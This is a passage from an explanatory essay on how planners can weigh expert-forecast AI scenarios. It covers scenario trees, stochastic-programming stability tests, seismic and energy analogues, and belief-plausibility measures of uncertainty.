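0.10 × 5% + 0.90 × 0.1% = 0.59%,

and if the weight is 20%, it is 1.08%. The risk nearly doubles. Yet the scenarios explain less than 4% of the variance in whether the disaster happens, because even under rapid progress it usually doesn't. An insurer would care about the doubling, and a variance decomposition would hardly register it.

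The growth figures also leave out some of the extremes, because Karger and colleagues capped growth at 10% a year to stop a few forecasts from dominating the variance. Some experts predicted much more. The scenarios are coarse, and the rapid one has no upper limit.

A hypothetical case shows how the cap and the coarse scenarios can matter. Suppose rapid progress has a weight of 14% and brings growth of 3% nine times in ten and 13% otherwise. This spread adds 1.26 to the variance within scenarios, more than half of the economists' actual total of 2.23. Recording the 13% as 10% cuts that contribution to 0.62. If the tree had a separate branch for the extreme case, all the variance from this spread would count as variance between scenarios. Karger and colleagues think that differing readings of the scenarios had little effect, because respondents who departed from the descriptions mostly made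 the same changes, assuming faster progress in cognitive tasks and slower progress in robotics. This addresses the concern about ambiguity better than the one about extremes. They also warn policymakers not to plan only for the median outcome, since rapid progress could bring a deep fall in labour force participation.

LEAP's 2026 surveys asked about much larger differences between scenarios. The Forecasting Research Institute reports forecasts of cybercrime and of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* gives forecasts of the benefits. In the last three columns of this table, all the weight that doesn't go to rapid progress goes to slow progress, because the summaries give no figures for the moderate scenario:

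| Median expert forecast | Slow | Rapid | Rapid weighted 10% | Rapid weighted 20% | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 0.17% | 0.26% | +53% |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% | 2.8% | 3.6% | +29% |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI, 2031 | $46bn | $70bn | $48.4bn | $50.8bn | +5% |
| Deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria, 2050 | 1.65m | 0.5m | 1.54m | 1.42m | −7% |
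| US life expectancy, 2100 | 85 | 95 | 86 | 87 | +1% |

If the moderate scenario is riskier than the slow one, the percentage changes for catastrophe are too high. But the absolute changes are large. A catastrophe of this kind would kill at least 800 million people, so raising its probability by 0.09 percentage points adds about 750,000 expected deaths by 2030. These figures rely on a median answer to a question about a tiny probability, and people estimate tiny probabilities badly. A planner should therefore check whether the plan would stay the same if the forecast for the rapid scenario were 0.1% or 3%, as well as if the scenario weights changed.

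The benefits have a long tail too. Under rapid progress, LEAP's median expert gave a one-in-ten chance that advanced economies would grow by at least 10% a year in 2050. Capping growth at 10% would have counted every outcome in that tenth of the distribution as 10% growth.

Planners can prepare for other risks without scenario weights. LEAP's median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. Superforecasters said 70% and the public 35%. Under all three forecasts, preparing for such an event is worthwhile if it costs less than 35% of the loss it would avert.

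### Testing a plan on more than one tree

Operations researchers have a formal version of these checks. In stochastic programming, a computer searches for the decision with the lowest expected cost over a scenario tree. In a two-stage problem, the planner makes one decision, such as how much to build, before knowing the scenario, and a second, such as what to buy in an emergency, afterwards. Different trees can represent the same uncertainty, so researchers want to know how much the answer depends on the tree.

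Kaut and Wallace (2007), in *Evaluation of scenario-generation methods for stochastic programming*, set minimum requirements for methods of building trees. *Stable optimisation-based scenario generation via game theoretic approach* (2023) writes out their two stability conditions. Let f(x; T) be the expected cost of plan x on tree T, and let x₁ and x₂ be the best plans for trees T₁ and T₂. In-sample stability means that

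f(x₁; T₁) ≈ f(x₂; T₂),

so each plan looks about equally costly on its own tree. Out-of-sample stability means that

f(x₁; ξ) ≈ f(x₂; ξ),

so the two plans cost about the same in the real world, ξ. Nobody can run the real world many times, so researchers use a very large reference tree.

The measure that costs 10 and averts 80 shows why both tests are necessary. Suppose one tree gives rapid progress a probability of 12% and another gives it 13%. The best plan under the first tree is to do nothing, at an expected cost of 9.6. Under the second, it is to buy the measure, at a cost of 10. The trees easily pass the in-sample test, even though the plans are opposites. If the true probability is 12.5%, both plans have an expected cost of 10, so the reversal does no harm. But if the true probability is 40%, doing nothing has an expected cost of 32, while the measure still costs 10.

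*A multi-period multi-product stochastic inventory problem with order-based loan* (2020) shows how researchers use the tests. The study compared trees with 20 to 180 scenarios in steps of 20, chose 140 because the costs had levelled off, and accepted the trees because the gaps between solutions were all below 5%. More scenarios help there because each is another sample from a known distribution. An AI tree has no such distribution, so each added branch would be another judgement.

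The lecture notes *Quality measures for scenario trees* add that a tree with little error will be stable, but a stable tree may still have a large error. They also describe a test that needs no reference tree. The analyst finds the best plan for each tree and calculates its cost on all the others. With the two surveys' weights, this gives:

| | Cost if rapid is 10% | Cost if rapid is 20% |
|---|---|---|
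| Best plan for 10%: do nothing | 8 | 16 |
| Best plan for 20%: buy the measure | 10 | 10 |

Buying the measure is at most 2 worse than the alternative, while doing nothing can be 6 worse. The table also works for larger problems, as long as somebody has published at least two credible sets of weights.

For tree-building methods that produce only one tree of a given size, *Stable optimisation-based scenario generation via game theoretic approach* repeats a suggestion to compare trees of slightly different sizes. This suits AI trees, which researchers draw by hand. They could split "rapid" in two or merge "slow" with "moderate", elicit the weights again from similar experts, and see whether the plan changes.

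Dupačová, in *Ways and means with scenarios*, covers the case in which there are no reliable data and both the scenarios and their probabilities come from experts. No conclusion about the truly best decision is possible then, but the planner can still calculate bounds on the cost and test how the plan responds to other weights. One way is to "contaminate" the original weights P₀ with a rival set P:

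mixed weights = (1 − λ)P₀ + λP

The planner then raises λ from 0 to 1. If rapid progress has a probability of 10% under P₀ and 20% under P, the mixed weight reaches the threshold of 12.5% at λ = 0.25. Anyone who puts more than a quarter of their trust in the rival survey should buy the measure. Whether the survey deserves that much trust is often easier to judge than whether the chance of rapid progress is above 12.5%.

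Computers can also produce the missing scenarios. *Using a generative model for out-of-sample testing of two-stage stochastic programs* (2026) used a statistical model to create new scenarios with the same individual distributions and correlations as a small original set. In a study of how to protect a power grid, decisions checked on these scenarios performed about as well as decisions checked on computationally demanding physical simulations. The method could just as easily add to an AI panel's scenarios, but with no simulation or record to compare them with, the new scenarios would only repeat the panel's beliefs.

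### Earthquakes and energy research

Seismologists have used weighted trees for decades. The branches of a seismic logic tree are rival models of where earthquakes start and how strongly the ground shakes, and the weights experts give these models determine the estimated yearly chance of severe shaking at a site. In the 1980s, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory did such a study for 69 nuclear plant sites east of the Rocky Mountains, with 11 experts on earthquake sources and five on ground motion. One of the five favoured a model that predicted much stronger shaking than the other experts' models, and that model largely determined the average hazard estimate at many sites. The analysts therefore also calculated the results without that expert's input.

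A parallel study for the electricity industry produced much lower means, but the two studies' medians were closer together. If one of five equally weighted experts gives a figure 20 times as high as everyone else's, the mean rises to 4.8 times the others' figure, but the median doesn't change. In 1997 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission based its reference level for new plants on the median, at 1 in 100,000 a year. A decade later its guidance introduced an approach based on the mean. Using the median made the regulation less sensitive to one expert by ignoring how bad that expert thought things could be. Someone trying to minimise expected losses needs to use the mean and look closely at the expert whose estimate affects it most.

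Energy research planners have faced disagreement between whole panels of experts. Erin Baker, Valentina Bosetti and Ahti Salo used cost forecasts that three research teams had elicited from experts on five low-carbon technologies. They kept the teams' forecasts separate rather than averaging them, and discarded a research portfolio only if another did better under every team's forecasts. They then looked for investments that the surviving portfolios had in common. An AI planner could treat the two surveys of the 2030 scenarios the same way.

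Even a portfolio that looks good to every panel may rest on an error that the panels share. In 2021, Jing Meng and colleagues compared older forecasts for six energy technologies with actual costs in 2019. The experts' ranges contained the actual cost much less often than ranges from simple statistical models did, and nearly all the forecasts, from both experts and models, underestimated progress. Forecasters of AI benchmarks have mostly erred in the same direction, so a planner whose range for the probability of rapid progress is 5% to 30% should also test the plan at 50%.

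### Planning without probabilities

Some planners prefer not to use weights. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) gives British officials five scenarios for testing policies and treats their likelihoods as out of scope. It argues that when even the range of possible outcomes is unknown, more data and probability calculations can't remove the uncertainty. The first edition started with five uncertainties, each with two extremes, which makes 32 combinations. Removing the implausible ones left 13, from which experts voted for the five that seemed most diverse and informative. The 2026 edition uses six uncertainties and again has five scenarios, from "Slow Burn" to "Take-Off".

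The real future may combine elements of several of these scenarios or move from one to another, so their probabilities would not have to add up to 100%, as those of branches in a scenario tree would. The scenarios are well suited to finding the conditions in which a policy fails. For example, it is useful for an official to learn that a retraining scheme fails when AI displaces most office workers, however likely that is to happen.

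Sarma and colleagues take a position in between, using forecasts to choose which futures to prepare for. They separate policies that help in almost any future, such as government expertise in evaluating AI, from policies that make sense only if advanced AI comes early or late. They also point out that preparing for every sufficiently bad outcome can, taken to extremes, justify almost any precaution. Money spent on an unlikely scenario isn't available for present problems, and badly designed rules can hold back research without anyone being able to measure how much was lost.

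Decision analysts usually reply that a planner who leaves out the weights still has implicit ones. A planner who spends 10 to avert a loss of 80 that occurs only under rapid progress is acting as though the probability of rapid progress were above 12.5%, and one who refuses is acting as though it were lower. The choice of scenarios can also suggest weights. In the British set, two scenarios have slowing progress, two have continuing progress and one has a take-off. An official who gave each scenario equal attention would be treating the take-off as a 20% possibility, although nobody estimated that. The document also calls some developments "likely" or "expected" in its key findings, so it still contains judgements of probability, expressed in words.

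The reply is strongest when money is limited. Suppose a department can afford only one of two equally priced measures. The first averts a loss of 80 under rapid progress, and the second averts a loss of 30 under slow progress. With the median weights from the economic-effects survey, 10% for rapid and 30% for slow, the expected savings are 8 and 9, so the second is better. With LEAP's weights of 20% and 24%, they are 16 and about 7, so the first is better. A stress test would only show what the department already knew, that each measure helps in one scenario and not in the other.

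Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, accepts the need for numbers but thinks one probability is not enough. He describes a six-sided die of which you have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. The probability of a star is at least 1/6, which Lohn calls the Belief, because you have seen one star. It is at most 4/6, the Plausibility, because you have seen two blanks. The gap between the two is ignorance, which a single estimate of 1/3, based on the sides you have seen, would leave out. An expert can instead give three numbers that sum to 1: certainty that the event will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). For the die they are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6.

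Two experts who both say 25% can then mean very different things. One may assign 0.25 to evidence for the event, 0.75 to evidence against it and 0 to ignorance. The other may assign 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996, and so know almost nothing. Lohn calculates the probability as C/(C + N), which is 25% for both. But the second expert's C and N are so small that if the evidence against the event fell from 0.003 to 0.001, the probability would jump to 50%, although the expert would still know almost nothing. A survey that recorded only the probability would make this negligible change look like a large revision.

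Belief and Plausibility also have stability problems. In Lohn's example, two experts are 15% and 20% confident of a catastrophe. If the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance, the experts' combined Belief is 32%. If they represent confidence that no catastrophe will happen, the combined Belief is 4.2% under one standard rule and 3% under another, which gives a Plausibility of 32%. The same two statements can therefore produce a Belief from 3% to 32%, depending on what the experts meant and how the analyst combines them. Lohn calls this variety of results an important shortcoming. He also concedes that experts have had less practice with these quantities than with probabilities and may judge them less accurately.

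The extra numbers don't always settle the decision either. If the Belief in rapid progress is 5% and its Plausibility is 60%, a threshold of 12.5% lies between them, so a cautious planner would buy the measure and a sceptical one would not. With a threshold of 2%, both would buy it, because even the Belief is high enough. Lohn's practical advice is to keep asking experts for the probability, and also to ask how strong the evidence is for and against the event. The two extra questions take little effort, and a planner could learn from the answers whether a 10% weight comes from good evidence against rapid progress or from hardly any evidence. If there is hardly any evidence, waiting for a milestone is likely to be worth more, because the next piece of evidence could change the weight a lot.
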